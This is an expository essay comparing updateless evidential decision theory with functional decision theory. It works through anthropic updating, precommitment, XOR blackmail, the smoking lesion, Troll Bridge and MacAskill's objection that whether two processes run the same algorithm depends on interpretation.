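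Fallenstein considers two ways to rescue updating. An agent could rule out a world only if the agent would be absent from it under *every* policy. This gives sensible advice here, but Fallenstein finds it arbitrary because the advice could depend on which acts we list as possible. Alternatively, the agent could keep its prior but assign zero value to worlds where the version of it that faces the decision doesn't exist. This gives the same advice as updating when the choice doesn't affect whether that version exists. But with the button, pressing scores 494.5 and not pressing scores 5, so the agent still presses.

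Scoring such worlds as zero also makes an agent's decisions depend on where zero falls on its utility scale. Normally, adding the same constant to every utility changes no decisions. But suppose Omega creates an agent only if it predicts that the agent will press a certain button. An agent that scores worlds without it as zero presses whenever it values the resulting world above zero, so adding a constant can change its decision. Fallenstein finds no concept of "the utility of not existing" in ordinary updating. Fallenstein sees no better way to update in general and concludes that agents should not try. In ordinary problems, an updateless agent will behave as if it updated anyway.

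The button is a strong objection to combining updating with evidential reasoning, but a much weaker objection to updating itself. A follower of CDT could take the button as evidence about the past and still refuse to press it, because pressing has no effect on what happened to humanity. An FDT agent that updated on having the button could also refuse, because humanity's fate does not depend on its decision function. A defender of EDT could instead accept the odd result as another case where an act is good news without causing anything good. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* gives this response to similar cases.

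### Can anyone commit before existing?

In *Naturalized induction*, Oesterheld's main doubt about LZEDT is that ignoring your own existence often gives counterintuitive advice. Oesterheld adds that even ordinary updatelessness is "best justified via precommitment". An agent that expects to face Transparent Newcomb benefits from precommitting. To justify ignoring its own existence in the same way, it would need to have precommitted before it existed.

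Armstrong (2017), in *Acausal trade*, considers a case in which Omega tells you there was a 50% chance that you would have been born as somebody else, with radically different and foolish values. If the two possible people could have negotiated beforehand, they might have agreed that whichever one was born would do something for the other's values. Armstrong thinks you have nothing to gain from honoring this deal now, because the other person doesn't exist and will never do anything for you. From the earliest moment of your life, you already know that you were the one born.

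Armstrong applies the same reasoning to a version of counterfactual mugging that depends on whether 17 × 19 is 323. An agent that is briefly unsure of the answer might consider committing to pay before working it out. Armstrong advises it to do the multiplication first. Likewise, an agent that first hears of counterfactual mugging when Omega says the coin landed tails was lucky to learn the result before committing, and has no reason to give up that advantage by paying.

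There are exceptions, and in each one somebody real can gain from the deal. If Omega simulated both possible people before either was born, the simulations could gain from a deal, and you might honor it if you couldn't tell whether you were one of them. A large network of existing agents might enforce such deals. Or there might be other worlds in which you don't exist, and you might care what happens there. Armstrong regards this last case as ordinary *acausal trade*, in which agents that cannot communicate each help the other because they expect the other to do the same.

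In Procreation, you can't commit yourself to having children until after your father has had you, so the commitment can't make your birth more likely and would leave you 30 worse off. An engineer, who exists before you do, could build you to ignore the fact that you exist. But the engineer would be serving their own goals, using a prior that already includes their own existence. If the engineer only wanted you to have a good life once built, they would do better to build you to stay childless. Precommitment therefore supports paying in Parfit's hitchhiker but doesn't support having children in Procreation. A defender of FDT who wants both answers needs another reason for having children.

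### Commit if you can, otherwise update

Anthony DiGiovanni's *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (2024) turns this boundary into a general position. An EDT agent chooses the best act available to it, given everything it knows. Committing to a policy is an act, so the agent often should commit before it learns something, if it can. If it hasn't committed, it should update on what it learns. In counterfactual mugging, it would pay if it had committed beforehand, but an agent "born into" the problem should refuse.

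The defence responds to a betting argument against agents that update on how many observers each world contains. In this version of Sleeping Beauty, tails again means a second waking. Before the toss, someone offers Beauty a bet that wins $17 on heads and loses $14 on tails, which is worth $1.50 on average. Each time she wakes, she can take another bet that loses $19 on heads and wins $6 on tails. If she is a thirder who follows EDT, she gives tails a probability of 2/3 and expects to win twice if it is tails, so she values this bet at 1/3 × (−$19) + 2/3 × $12, or about $1.67, and accepts it. But if she accepts every bet, she loses $2 whichever way the coin lands.

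DiGiovanni replies that Beauty would avoid this trap if she could commit herself on Sunday, because she would plan to take only the first bet. If she can't commit herself, she wakes up believing that tails is more likely, and taking the second bet is the best she can do. She has no reason to refuse it just because her earlier self would have preferred a different combination of bets. DiGiovanni also finds it odd to adjust beliefs about the world to suit a decision theory. On that approach, someone unsure whether EDT or CDT was correct would have to be correspondingly unsure how to weigh the evidence.

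The sure loss is little evidence about whether choosers should ignore their own existence. Beauty wakes at least once however the coin lands, so knowing that she exists doesn't favor either result. A halfer who uses that knowledge still gives tails a probability of 1/2, values the second bet at 0.5 × (−$19) + 0.5 × $12 = −$3.50, and declines it. DiGiovanni notes that even halfers can accept a sure loss in some cases where several agents make the same decision on slightly different evidence. But those bets also exploit how agents count their copies, and give no special reason to consider worlds that contain no copies.

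DiGiovanni's later essay *Against dynamic consistency* bases this position on the philosopher Brian Hedden's idea of time-slice rationality. On this view, "you" at different times are in principle no more a single decision-maker than you and other people are. You may have good reasons to keep your earlier self's promises, but rationality itself doesn't require consistency with earlier plans. If your own past plans have no special authority, it is hard to see why plans from before your birth should.

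Dai questioned the 2024 defence of updating by asking why, if updating is correct, hardly any agent will do it. Dai's reasoning was that agents that can rewrite themselves will usually want to stop updating and will pass this trait on to their successors, so almost every agent in the universe may end up updateless. DiGiovanni answered that those agents have predecessors who bound them not to update, while people today do not.

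Dai then asked how far back an agent should go. Suppose you decide to become updateless with respect to the beliefs you hold today once you have solved the relevant philosophical problems. After solving them, you may reflect that at fifteen you would have made the same decision about the beliefs you held then, if you had known about the idea. It is a historical accident that you didn't make that decision, so why not act as if you had?

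This is perhaps the best way to extend the commitment argument to a time before the agent existed, since any date for the prior looks arbitrary if the agent may pretend to have committed earlier than it did. But the agent's first moment is a natural place to stop, because nobody existed before then who could have failed to commit by accident. DiGiovanni would not go back even to age fifteen, because an agent that updates now is making no mistake from its present point of view.

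### Caring less about worlds without yourself

In response to Fallenstein, Dai suggested that an agent might care less about worlds in which it doesn't exist, without ignoring them entirely. Suppose the reward in counterfactual mugging is $101 instead of $10,000, and the request is still for $100. A fully updateless agent should pay, since it expects to gain 50 cents. An agent that cared slightly less about the world with the reward would refuse.

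In One Button Per World, suppose that world 2 contains no instance of you but contains an agent that always acts as you do. Suppose also that you weight outcomes there by *k*, where 1 is full concern and 0 is none. Pressing is then worth 0.5 − 25*k*. Someone who had ruled out world 2 would press, but you should press only if *k* is below 0.02.

This kind of discounting makes no difference in Procreation, because never existing already scores zero and multiplying by *k* leaves it at zero. An agent that doesn't care at all about worlds without itself still compares 70 with (1 − *r*) × 100, and has children if *r* is above 0.3. Not caring about a world is different from knowing that it isn't real, as with Fallenstein's button.

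Dai's other suggestion was to divide the agent's values in two. Its concern for others would be updateless, while its concern for itself would change with what it observed. Only the agent's own life is at stake in Procreation, so this agent would presumably stay childless once it knew that it existed. In One Button Per World, it would refuse to press the button if the harm fell on other people. This fits many people's intuitions better than a single rule for both problems. But Dai acknowledges elsewhere that an agent that could rewrite itself would want to get rid of values that shift in this way. Humans seem to have such values, and Dai considers what to do about them a big open problem.

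Some readers think the whole dispute is about values, because FDT agents care about all their possible selves and CDT agents care only about the one that is choosing. Others object that a decision theory doesn't specify what an agent values. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, an FDT agent cooperates for its own benefit, even if it doesn't care about its twin. The explanation in terms of values fits Procreation better, since the agent there makes its actual life worse for the sake of a chance of existing, which it no longer needs because it already exists.

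### FDT as a theory of commitment

According to a 2026 proposal, CDT and EDT address which act is rational, while FDT and updateless decision theory address which acts you should commit to, even if they will be irrational when the time comes. Everyone can agree that a traveler in the desert would do well to commit to paying the driver. The proposal therefore recommends making a single "great commitment", as soon as possible, to always do what it would have been good to have committed to. Someone who has made this commitment acts like an FDT agent but needn't believe that choices affect the past or that unreal worlds matter. The proposal's author thinks that the approach makes the theories' recommendations easier to accept but ultimately fails, because a full justification would have to settle those metaphysical questions.

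This reading makes good sense of problems that arise after the commitment, but its implications for Procreation are less clear. You make the great commitment as a living person whose father has already chosen, so promising to have children gains you nothing. But the author wants the commitment to cover unforeseen situations, including a version of counterfactual mugging that depends on a mathematical fact instead of a coin flip. If you may ask what you would have promised before you knew a piece of arithmetic, you could also ask what you would have promised before you knew that you would be born. For *r* above 0.3, you would have promised to have children. Since you did not yet exist to make that promise, the benefits of making real commitments can't be the reason for keeping it.

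## Do the two theories disagree when existence is not at stake?

The answers to One Button Per World and Procreation both depend on whether an agent uses the fact that it exists. It would be easier to tell UEDT and FDT apart if they also disagreed in some problem where the agent certainly exists. Carlsmith asked for such a case at the start of the *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, and nobody had a simple one.

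Nick Beckstead, the other philosopher in the conversation, wondered about the smoking lesion. Demski replied that even ordinary EDT and CDT agree there, and that cases where they differ are harder to find than people realize. Demski's example of a real difference was Troll Bridge, a puzzle about an agent that reasons about its own logic, where EDT fails and versions of FDT often succeed.

Garrabrant thought it was easy to separate EDT from CDT when both update, and gave XOR blackmail as an example. Garrabrant said that to separate their updateless versions, "you need to cheat" by giving the agent beliefs that an ideal reasoner would not have, but added that all real agents have such beliefs. Garrabrant partly believed that UEDT is correct for an ideal reasoner that identifies with its algorithm, but that an agent can bring about a catastrophe by pretending to be ideal.

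### Six theories

MacDermott and colleagues classify decision theories in two ways. An agent can suppose that it makes a choice by conditioning on it, as in EDT, by intervening in a graph of physical causes, as in CDT, or by intervening in a graph that also contains logical dependence, as in FDT. It can do any of these with or without updating, which makes six theories. If *x* is the observation, agents that update maximize

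E[*V* | act, *x*] or E[*V* | do(act), *x*],

and agents that don't update maximize

E[*V* | policy] or E[*V* | do(policy)].

Each formula with *do* covers two theories, because the graph can be physical or logical. Suppose the twins in the prisoner's dilemma are programs compiled (translated into instructions a machine can run) from the same source code. In a physical graph, an intervention changes only the compiled program on one machine. In a logical graph, it changes how the code compiles everywhere, so the twin changes too.

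| Theory | How the agent supposes a choice | Updates? | Newcomb | Transparent Newcomb | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | conditions | yes | one box | two boxes | cooperate |
| CDT | intervenes, physical graph | yes | two boxes | two boxes | defect |
| Updating FDT | intervenes, logical graph | yes | one box | two boxes | cooperate |
| UEDT | conditions | no | one box | one box | cooperate |
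| Updateless CDT | intervenes, physical graph | no | one box | one box | defect |
| FDT | intervenes, logical graph | no | one box | one box | cooperate |

UEDT and FDT agree in all three problems. EDT and the updating version of FDT also agree with each other in all three, but MacDermott and colleagues expect them to disagree about XOR blackmail. Agreement in these three problems is therefore weak evidence that two theories are the same.

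MacDermott and colleagues accept UEDT as a substitute for FDT partly because its followers could learn by observation how well agents with each policy tend to do. But policies are harder to observe than acts. If we watch an agent find an empty box in Transparent Newcomb, we don't see what it would have done with a full one. We would have to watch it in both situations or read its code.

The match also can't settle how the theories treat existence, because the graphs have variables for the agent's policy, act, prediction and payoff, but none for whether the agent exists. MacDermott and colleagues argue that an evidential theory need not distinguish between a physical agent and its algorithm, because evidence about what you decide is evidence about what agents like you decide, and vice versa. This is reasonable if you exist in every outcome, but in One Button Per World, drawing the distinction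 can reverse the advice.

### XOR blackmail

Soares and Levinstein use XOR blackmail to argue against EDT. ("XOR" is the logician's term for "exactly one of the two".) A homeowner hears a rumor that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor finds out whether the rumor is true. It then sends her a letter if and only if exactly one of these holds:

- she has no termites, and she will pay the predictor $1,000 on receiving the letter;
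- she has termites, and she will not pay.

The letter explains all this. She receives it and must decide whether to pay.

Under EDT, she conditions on having the letter. If she pays, she has no termites and loses $1,000. If she refuses, she has termites and loses $1,000,000. EDT therefore recommends paying, even though paying has no effect on the termites. CDT and the updating version of FDT recommend refusing, because the termites don't depend on her act or on her decision function.

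To apply UEDT, we compare policies before any letter arrives. Suppose the prior probability of termites is 1% and the predictor is perfect. A homeowner whose policy is to pay gets no letter if she has termites, and loses $1,000,000. If she has none, she gets the letter and pays $1,000. Her expected loss is 0.01 × $1,000,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $10,990. A homeowner whose policy is to refuse loses $1,000,000 if she has termites and nothing otherwise, so her expected loss is $10,000. UEDT therefore recommends refusing.

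FDT gives the same two figures, because setting the function's output changes whether the letter arrives but not whether there are termites. Soares and Levinstein's own formula gives the same advice, but with a gap of $1,000 instead of $990, because it counts the $1,000 payment even when the payer has termites and would get no letter.

EDT goes wrong here because the letter creates a correlation between the homeowner's policy and the termites. Similarly, if someone tosses two coins and tells you that exactly one landed heads, you can work out how one landed by looking at the other, though neither affected the other. A follower of UEDT ignores the letter, so for her the policy and the termites remain independent.

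But UEDT gives this answer only if the policy was not already evidence about termites. Suppose people who pay blackmailers are also more careful with their houses. If payers have termites 1% of the time, UEDT recommends paying as long as refusers have them more than about 1.1% of the time. FDT still recommends refusing, unless the termites depend on the decision function.

UEDT and FDT also agree in the case that critics of FDT cite most often, which the philosopher William MacAskill devised. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) gives a simplified version. You must take one of two boxes. Taking the right one will cover your home in glitter, which takes hours to clean up. You can see a live bomb in the left one. A predictor put the bomb there if and only if it expected you to take the right box on seeing a bomb, and it errs once in a trillion trillion times.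 Both theories recommend taking the left box and burning to death.

UEDT also recommends taking the left box. Before you look, a policy of taking the left box has a one in a trillion trillion chance of killing you, while the other policy will almost certainly take up an afternoon. Finding this advice absurd is a reason to reject updatelessness, but not to prefer UEDT to FDT. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory* likewise treats updating and the choice between conditionals and counterfactuals as separate questions, and says that the evidential version of the commitment "just works".

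### The smoking lesion

A correlation that exists before any observation would be a better test, since skipping the update can't remove it. The smoking lesion problem has one, because the lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking, while smoking itself is harmless. *Smoking Lesion*, a page on the Alignment Forum, recommends a different example because this one confuses people who know that smoking causes cancer in real life.

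Let smoking be worth $1,000 and cancer cost $1,000,000. Suppose that 80% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers have the lesion, which always causes cancer. If an agent treats its own choice as evidence of the lesion at these rates, smoking is worth $1,000 − $800,000 = −$799,000 and abstaining is worth −$100,000. On this calculation, EDT and UEDT recommend abstaining. FDT recommends smoking, because smoking is pleasant and the lesion does not depend on the agent's decision function.

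The *tickle defense*, which the philosopher Ellery Eells developed in the early 1980s, is an argument that EDT recommends smoking too. If the lesion makes people smoke by giving them a craving, the agent can notice the craving (the "tickle") before it decides. Suppose that 80% of people with the craving have the lesion, whether or not they give in to it. An agent that feels the craving already believes that it has an 80% chance of cancer, and its choice gives it no further evidence about that. Smoking is then worth −$799,000 and abstaining −$800,000, so the agent smokes.

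Philosophers disagree about whether introspection can do this. Huttegger explains in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* that critics have used models of how people deliberate to argue that it can't. Huttegger replies that it sometimes can, on an adequate understanding of deliberation, and calls this a modest proposal.

UEDT needs a different version of the defense, because its followers don't condition on the craving. They can instead compare a policy of smoking if they have the craving with a policy of never smoking. If the lesion affects only what people feel, and not how they respond to their feelings, it is equally common under both policies. The first policy is then better, because it adds the pleasure of smoking and has no downside. UEDT and FDT therefore agree on this version of the problem.

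The two theories could still disagree if the lesion affected the policy itself, but then it is unclear what the agent is deciding. A commenter on *The Smoking Lesion doesn't really distinguish EDT from CDT* points out that if the lesion affects your ability to reason, you may be unable to carry out some of the strategies you are comparing. A commenter on *Counterfactuals Smoking Lesion vs Newcomb's* argues that we can't take a mathematically specified decision theory and ask what it would recommend "if it had the smoking lesion". A fixed procedure returns the same answer with or without a lesion, so if the lesion changes the answer, the agent is no longer following the procedure. Yudkowsky and Soares try to avoid this problem by using two decision functions in their version.

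*Is EDT correct?* describes a failed attempt to find a cleaner example. Its author imagined a law of physics that affects both whether agents chew gum and how many planets there are. An evidential agent might then decide whether to chew gum based on what its choice indicates about the number of planets. But the law would affect the choice only through the agent's impulses and values, and once the agent knows these, its choice should give it no further evidence about the planets. If the agent sometimes ignores its own conclusion and acts on impulse, the author suggests that it should regard itself as deciding on the conclusion rather than the final act. FDT's advice is similar, since the agent sets the output of its function rather than the movement of its body.

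### How much should the agent know about itself?

The tickle defense can conflict with UEDT, because it gives the agent information about itself that UEDT leaves out. An example from Soares and Levinstein, similar to the one about a predictor that checks for a gene, shows how. The predictor looks only at eye color, and it leaves the box empty for anyone with blue eyes because almost all blue-eyed people take both boxes. The agent has blue eyes and knows all this. FDT again recommends taking both boxes.

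Suppose that half of all people have blue eyes, and that 99% of them take both boxes while 99% of everyone else takes one. An EDT agent that knows its eyes are blue also takes both boxes, since it knows that the opaque one is empty. But if a UEDT agent's prior omits its eye color, having a policy of taking one box is evidence that its eyes are not blue. One-boxing is then worth $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000, as in the original problem. UEDT therefore recommends taking one box, and an agent with blue eyes that does so gets nothing.

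A defender of UEDT can reply that the agent chooses its policy by following UEDT and would choose the same one whatever its eye color, so the statistics about other people don't apply to it and it should take both boxes. This reply is sensible, but it requires the prior to include some knowledge of how the agent reasons.

FDT and UEDT can disagree in the ordinary version of Newcomb's problem when the agent knows a lot about itself. In the 2021 exchange, Demski argued that an EDT agent will learn to take both boxes if the predictor knows no more about its choice than it does, because it then learns nothing new about the prediction from its choice. A UEDT agent would also take both boxes if its prior contained everything the predictor had used. An FDT agent can know itself very well and still take one box, because the intervention overrides what it believed about its own output. FDT's advice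 therefore depends less on the agent's self-knowledge than UEDT's does, provided someone supplies the right graph.

### Agents that are merely similar

Beckstead raised a practical version of the problem by asking how many votes a candidate gains when you vote for them, if other voters resemble you. A commenter on the exchange proposed working this out for an election with ten voters and two candidates, A and B. Either every voter has a 60% chance of choosing A or every voter has a 60% chance of choosing B, and the two cases are equally likely.

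The commenter left the calculation for later. If you vote for A, the probability that the electorate favors A rises to 0.6, so each of the other nine voters chooses A with probability 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. If you vote for B, each of them chooses A with probability 0.48. Voting for A instead of B therefore raises the expected number of other votes for A by 9 × 0.04 = 0.36. If your policy is evidence in this way, UEDT counts your vote as 1.36 votes. FDT counts it as one, because people who merely share a mood don't compute your decision function.

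The tickle defense applies here too. If you already know which way you lean, you already have the evidence about the electorate that your vote could give you, and the extra 0.36 disappears. Demski answered Beckstead by suggesting that you use the correlation that remains after you forget "some" of what you know, which is usually much larger. Demski called this ad hoc, and it is, because you can get almost any figure between 1 and 1.36 by choosing what to forget.

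This difference matters more when the other agent's choice affects you directly. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, UEDT recommends cooperating whenever the other player's choice is more than about 50.05% likely to match yours. A commenter on *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* (2026) argues that until someone works out when two algorithms are similar enough, FDT agents can reliably cooperate only with exact copies. Evidential agents can cooperate with a wider range of agents, but the commenter thinks this cooperation is too unreliable to support useful theorems. So UEDT may be more cooperative than FDT in practice, but it is hard to be sure while FDT's notion of similarity is undefined.

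### Troll Bridge

In Sam Eisenstat's Troll Bridge, an agent can cross a bridge and get 10, or stay put and get 0. If the agent crosses for a bad reason, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10. In the simplest version, the troll does this if and only if the agent crosses and the standard axioms of arithmetic are inconsistent, meaning they can be used to prove a contradiction. Almost all mathematicians believe the axioms are consistent, so the bridge is safe. The problem does not depend on resemblance or on vague statistics.

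The agent looks for proofs about what each act would lead to, and takes the act with the best proven result. It reasons as follows:

1. Suppose I can prove "if I cross, I get −10", and I cross anyway.
2. I cross only after proving that crossing pays something better. I have then proved incompatible things about an act that I actually take, so my axioms are inconsistent.
3. The troll blows up the bridge when the axioms are inconsistent, so I do get −10.
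4. Therefore, if I can prove "if I cross, I get −10", that statement is true.
5. By Löb's theorem, if a system like mine can prove "if *S* is provable, then *S*", it can prove *S*. So I can prove "if I cross, I get −10".

The agent also proves that staying put yields 0, so it doesn't cross. Its caution is understandable, since it can't prove that its own axioms are consistent. But it has concluded that crossing *would* lead to an explosion, as if its choice could make arithmetic inconsistent.

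Eisenstat's argument also applies to an agent that weighs probabilities, which might be expected to do better because it could accept a tiny risk of inconsistency for the sake of the reward. The agent chooses by conditioning on its acts. It can't condition on an act with probability zero, so it follows a "chicken rule" and does anything it is certain it won't do. In this version, the troll blows up the bridge if the chicken rule is what makes the agent cross.

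Suppose again that the agent can prove "if I cross, I get −10". It gives probability zero to anything it can disprove, so its expected value conditional on crossing is −10. Since staying is worth 0, it would cross only because of the chicken rule, and the troll would then blow up the bridge. By Löb's theorem, the agent can again prove that crossing leads to −10 without the initial supposition. The agent refuses to cross however confident it is in its axioms, and would refuse even if it would lose only a millionth of a unit in the explosion. An agent that uses logical induction might cross safely for many rounds, then discover the proof and stop.

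The argument depends on treating one's own act like any other piece of information. The agent adds "I cross" to what it knows and accepts whatever follows, including that it must have crossed for a bad reason. People don't usually evaluate choices this way. A chess player considering an odd move asks how the game would go if they made it. They don't reason that only someone who had lost their mind would make that move, and that their later moves would therefore be terrible too.

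UEDT has the same problem as EDT here, because the agent observes nothing before it chooses, so it has no update to skip. FDT can avoid the problem if the consistency of arithmetic does not depend on the agent's function in the graph, because setting the output to "cross" then leaves the bridge standing. This is the clearest case of disagreement between the two theories when existence is not at stake, but it separates UEDT only from versions of FDT that use interventions, since the proof also applies to the evidential version of FDT.

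Demski's *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021) explains where an intervention stops the proof. Even if the agent has proved that crossing leads to −10, its counterfactual estimate for crossing can stay at 10. Step 2 then fails because the agent may cross for an ordinary reason. An agent could also escape by taking proofs less seriously, but Demski finds this unprincipled because the agent's decisions would then get worse as its beliefs became more logical.

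Demski nevertheless thinks that counterfactual estimates should equal conditional ones. Demski argues that if an agent's estimates differ, someone can offer it a set of bets on which it is certain to lose money. Eisenstat, who had presented Troll Bridge as an argument for counterfactuals, came to agree.

To reconcile the two arguments, Demski proposes that the agent compute its conditional and counterfactual estimates separately, so that they match in real situations but can differ inside a hypothetical one. If both estimates for crossing start at 10, the conditional estimate falls to −10 within the proof while the counterfactual one stays at 10, so the agent crosses and the proof fails. Without a proof that crossing is bad, both estimates remain at 10. Demski had not yet constructed a theory that works this way. If someone did, FDT with such counterfactuals would recommend the same action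 as UEDT in every real problem except those, like Troll Bridge, where conditioning leads the agent to the wrong choice.

### Why Dai prefers conditionals

Dai finds conditioning on facts about a program simpler and more elegant than reasoning with causal graphs, and knows of no compelling argument for using the graphs. But Dai acknowledges that evidential versions of updateless decision theory have unsolved problems, and supports research into causal versions as an alternative.

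The preference is partly historical. Updateless decision theory began as an evidential theory, and Dai thought co-authoring a paper on a causal version would make readers wonder what had changed. In the 2021 exchange, Soares recalls this disagreement as one reason Dai declined to co-author the FDT paper.

MacDermott and colleagues interpret Dai's theory differently. They note that Dai intended it to be evidential but that it seems to disagree with UEDT about the smoking lesion, and they prefer to think of its notion of dependence as logical and causal. Neither theory has a formal definition that would settle the matter. An agent that conditions on a program's output and finds no connection with the lesion will smoke, as will an agent that intervenes on the output, so we can't tell from an agent's choice which method it used.

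### Can results decide between them?

Yudkowsky and Soares often defend FDT by pointing out that its followers end up richer. According to a 2022 argument, this comparison is unfair because FDT addresses a different problem from EDT and CDT. Every decision problem includes an agent, which is normally a physical person or machine in EDT and CDT but an algorithm in FDT.

The argument's example is an invented "genetic decision theory", on which an agent is its genetic material. The theory therefore counts identical twins as a single agent and recommends that they cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma with each other. Its followers do better in that case than followers of CDT, but this is no reason to think that people are their genes.

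Readers objected that the genetic view is wrong, because identical twins often make different choices. A genetic cooperator would lose money to a twin who followed another theory. The author agreed and replied that we should therefore judge views of what an agent is by how well they predict such choices, rather than by how much money their followers make. Another reader suggested letting the theories compete in a simulated world full of predictors and hitchhikers. The author answered that the winner would depend on the mix of problems. FDT agents would do badly in a world with many cases like Procreation and well in one with many counterfactual muggings.

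The argument is too strong if it means that we can't compare the theories' advice, because two people can disagree about whether the twin in the other room is "really" you and still agree on how much money each choice earns. But it does show that some of FDT's apparent advantages over EDT come from regarding the agent as an algorithm. An EDT agent that regards itself the same way can reason that it smokes because its decision theory recommends smoking, and that this puts it in a different group from the smokers in the statistics. It then smokes, as an FDT agent would.

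A fair comparison of UEDT and FDT treats the agent as an algorithm in both. The remaining difference is that UEDT conditions on the algorithm's output, while FDT intervenes on it. Even then, the 2022 argument's author suspects that similar but non-identical twins need conditioning to cooperate, because what would follow if one algorithm gave a different answer may be too fragile to extend to another that is only roughly the same.

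## Does functional decision theory avoid having to find the agent in the world?

Oesterheld is partly right to exempt FDT and other logical decision theories from the problem of naturalized induction. An FDT agent never has to decide which worlds contain it, because it doesn't use its observations to rule worlds out. But it has to know which physical events depend on the output of its decision function, and finding that out may be just as hard.

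### The case for the exemption

An FDT agent can compare its possible outputs without picking out any process as itself. It takes into account every process in a world that depends on its decision function, and if there are none, its choice makes no difference there. Soares has argued that when your algorithm runs in many places, there is no further fact about which instance is really you. In the comments on *Naturalized induction*, Oesterheld recalls a similar point by Armstrong, that it shouldn't matter whether a predictor simulates you or uses a method that leaves no chance that you are the simulation.

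Dai commented there that the original updateless theory already dealt with naturalized induction in this way. Dai's agent and the worlds it cares about are all programs. The effect on a world of the agent's code returning "press" is then a mathematical question about two programs. The agent may not know the answer, but it doesn't have to interpret anything. Oesterheld agreed that logical theories avoid building bridges, but added that this did not seem to be why people had sought such theories.

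Dai's version makes the question precise but doesn't explain how to answer it. If a world is a program that tracks every atom, the agent still has to discover that the atoms in a particular computer move according to the agent's own code. Dai left this to an unspecified "mathematical intuition module".

### Two calculators

MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) argues that there may be no fact about whether two physical processes run the same algorithm. Its example compares an ordinary calculator with a foreign one that is identical except that it shows a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one doesn't. Asked for 6288 + 1048, the ordinary calculator shows 7336 and the foreign one shows −7336.

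If the minus sign has its usual meaning abroad, the foreign calculator adds the numbers and then reverses the sign, so it runs a different algorithm. But if people there write a minus sign in front of positive numbers, the two calculators run the same algorithm and differ only in notation. The physical facts are the same in both cases. MacAskill concludes that a process runs a particular algorithm only under an interpretation of its inputs and outputs, and that the choice of interpretation is arbitrary.

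If the algorithm a physical process runs depends on how we interpret the process, then even a predictor that simulates you in Newcomb's problem runs your algorithm under some interpretations and not others. FDT would recommend taking one box under the interpretations where the predictor runs your algorithm, and both boxes under the rest. MacAskill expects the same problem for any account of when two algorithms are similar, or of when one process subjunctively depends on another.

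You might also find too many copies of your decision algorithm. On most accounts of computation, a single process runs many algorithms at once, so part of the US economy might happen to have the same structure as yours. To imagine your function returning something else, you would then have to imagine a different economy too, even though the economy is irrelevant to the boxes.

The calculators threaten FDT less than the economy does, because the dispute about the economy is over whether it depends on your function at all. One reader answered that if 2 + 2 were 5, the ordinary calculator would show 5 and the foreign one would show −5. Whatever we call the foreign calculator's algorithm, its display varies with the answer to the sum, and an FDT agent needs only that. Similarly, if a predictor wrote its forecasts in a code that swapped "one box" and "two boxes", and could decode them, you would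 have the same reason as before to take one box.

### Demski's reply

Demski, who commented on a draft of MacAskill's critique, called the objection a big challenge for FDT but thought other views face it too. Demski wants there to be facts about which computations a physical system runs, because questions about consciousness and about who and where we are seem to require them. For example, whether an animal is suffering seems to depend on what its brain is computing. Someone who denies that such facts exist cannot hold that minds are computations.

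This is a reasonable defense of FDT against its rivals, but it undermines Oesterheld's exemption. If FDT needs facts about which processes run which computations, it is in much the same position as EDT.

Demski also suggests that logical counterfactuals could be subjective, as a prior is. Bayesians already accept that objective facts don't fix the probabilities describing a decision problem, though Demski grants that fewer free choices would be better. However, a defender of EDT could say the same about bridges, and argue that an EDT agent may start with an unjustified view of which processes are its instances if an FDT agent may start with an unjustified view of what depends on its function.

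Finally, Demski points to simplified models in which a logical decision theory is fully defined. In one, the agent's "possible" acts are those that a formal logic of provability does not rule out. Such models show that the theory is coherent, but they start from a mathematical description in which someone has already marked the agent's choice, so they do not show how to find that choice in the physical world. On the economy example, Demski agrees with MacAskill that a good account of computation must not imply that every algorithm is running everywhere, and regards meeting this requirement as one of the main obstacles to developing such an account. Soares and Levinstein likewise say that a full specification of FDT will require a theory of "algorithmic similarity".

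### Has the bridge gone, or has it moved?

The graph for Transparent Newcomb has a variable for the function's output on seeing a full box, and an arrow from that variable to what the agent does. Whoever draws the arrow has decided that light from a full box reaching certain eyes counts as the function receiving the input "full", and that certain hand movements count as the function returning "take both". These are translations between physics and observations or acts, which is what a phenomenological bridge provides. The graph needs similar translations for the predictor and any twins.

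FDT therefore still needs a bridge, but in the graph of what depends on the agent's function rather than in the agent's beliefs about where it is. This bridge also requires fewer distinctions. A bridge for EDT must settle which observations belong to which agent, which is why Oesterheld worried about telling insertion sort from merge sort. An FDT agent can ignore that difference, since both programs would return a different list if the correct order were different.

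Mistakes can also do less harm. In One Button Per World, *q* measures how closely the other agent's behavior is tied to the function's output. If *q* is 0.6 and you estimate it at 0.3, you value pressing at −7 instead of −14.5 and still leave the button alone. But if you miss the connection and set *q* to zero, you press, just as an EDT agent with the wrong bridge does.

### Three ways to link a function to the world

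An agent could look for processes that implement its algorithm, events correlated with its function's output (as in LZEDT), or events that subjunctively depend on that output (as in FDT).

| Link | What the agent needs to know | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Implementation | which physical processes run its algorithm | there may be no fact about this, or almost everything may count |
| Correlation | how probable each event is, given each possible output | two things can be correlated for reasons unrelated to the choice |
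| Subjunctive dependence | how each event would change if the output were different | no known experiment or theory reveals what would change |

Appealing to correlation works best for the rock that supposedly runs a program as it warms up. Someone has to work out the program's steps before they can write the table that pairs temperatures with steps, so we learn nothing new about the rock by learning what the program returns. The same goes for an economy that matches your algorithm once. If the economy kept matching it on new problems, we would have reason to doubt that the match was a coincidence.

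Correlation includes too much. MacAskill imagines a predictor that knows only whether you are Scottish or English, and that Scots tend to take one box while the English tend to take both. This predictor doesn't run your algorithm or anything like it, but if you didn't know your own nationality, your choice would still be evidence about the prediction. MacAskill expects FDT to treat this as a mere statistical regularity and recommend two boxes. He thinks most realistic versions of Newcomb's problem are like this.

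Demski is less sure what FDT would recommend. Suppose you are Scottish, 10% of Scots read a certain fairy tale as children, and reading it is connected with why you take both boxes. If you had chosen differently, perhaps that 10% would have too. This might not be enough to change the prediction, and Demski doubts that one should always take one box with such a crude predictor anyway. But the example shows how much FDT's advice depends on what we hold fixed when we imagine a different output, and FDT has no rule for deciding what to hold fixed.

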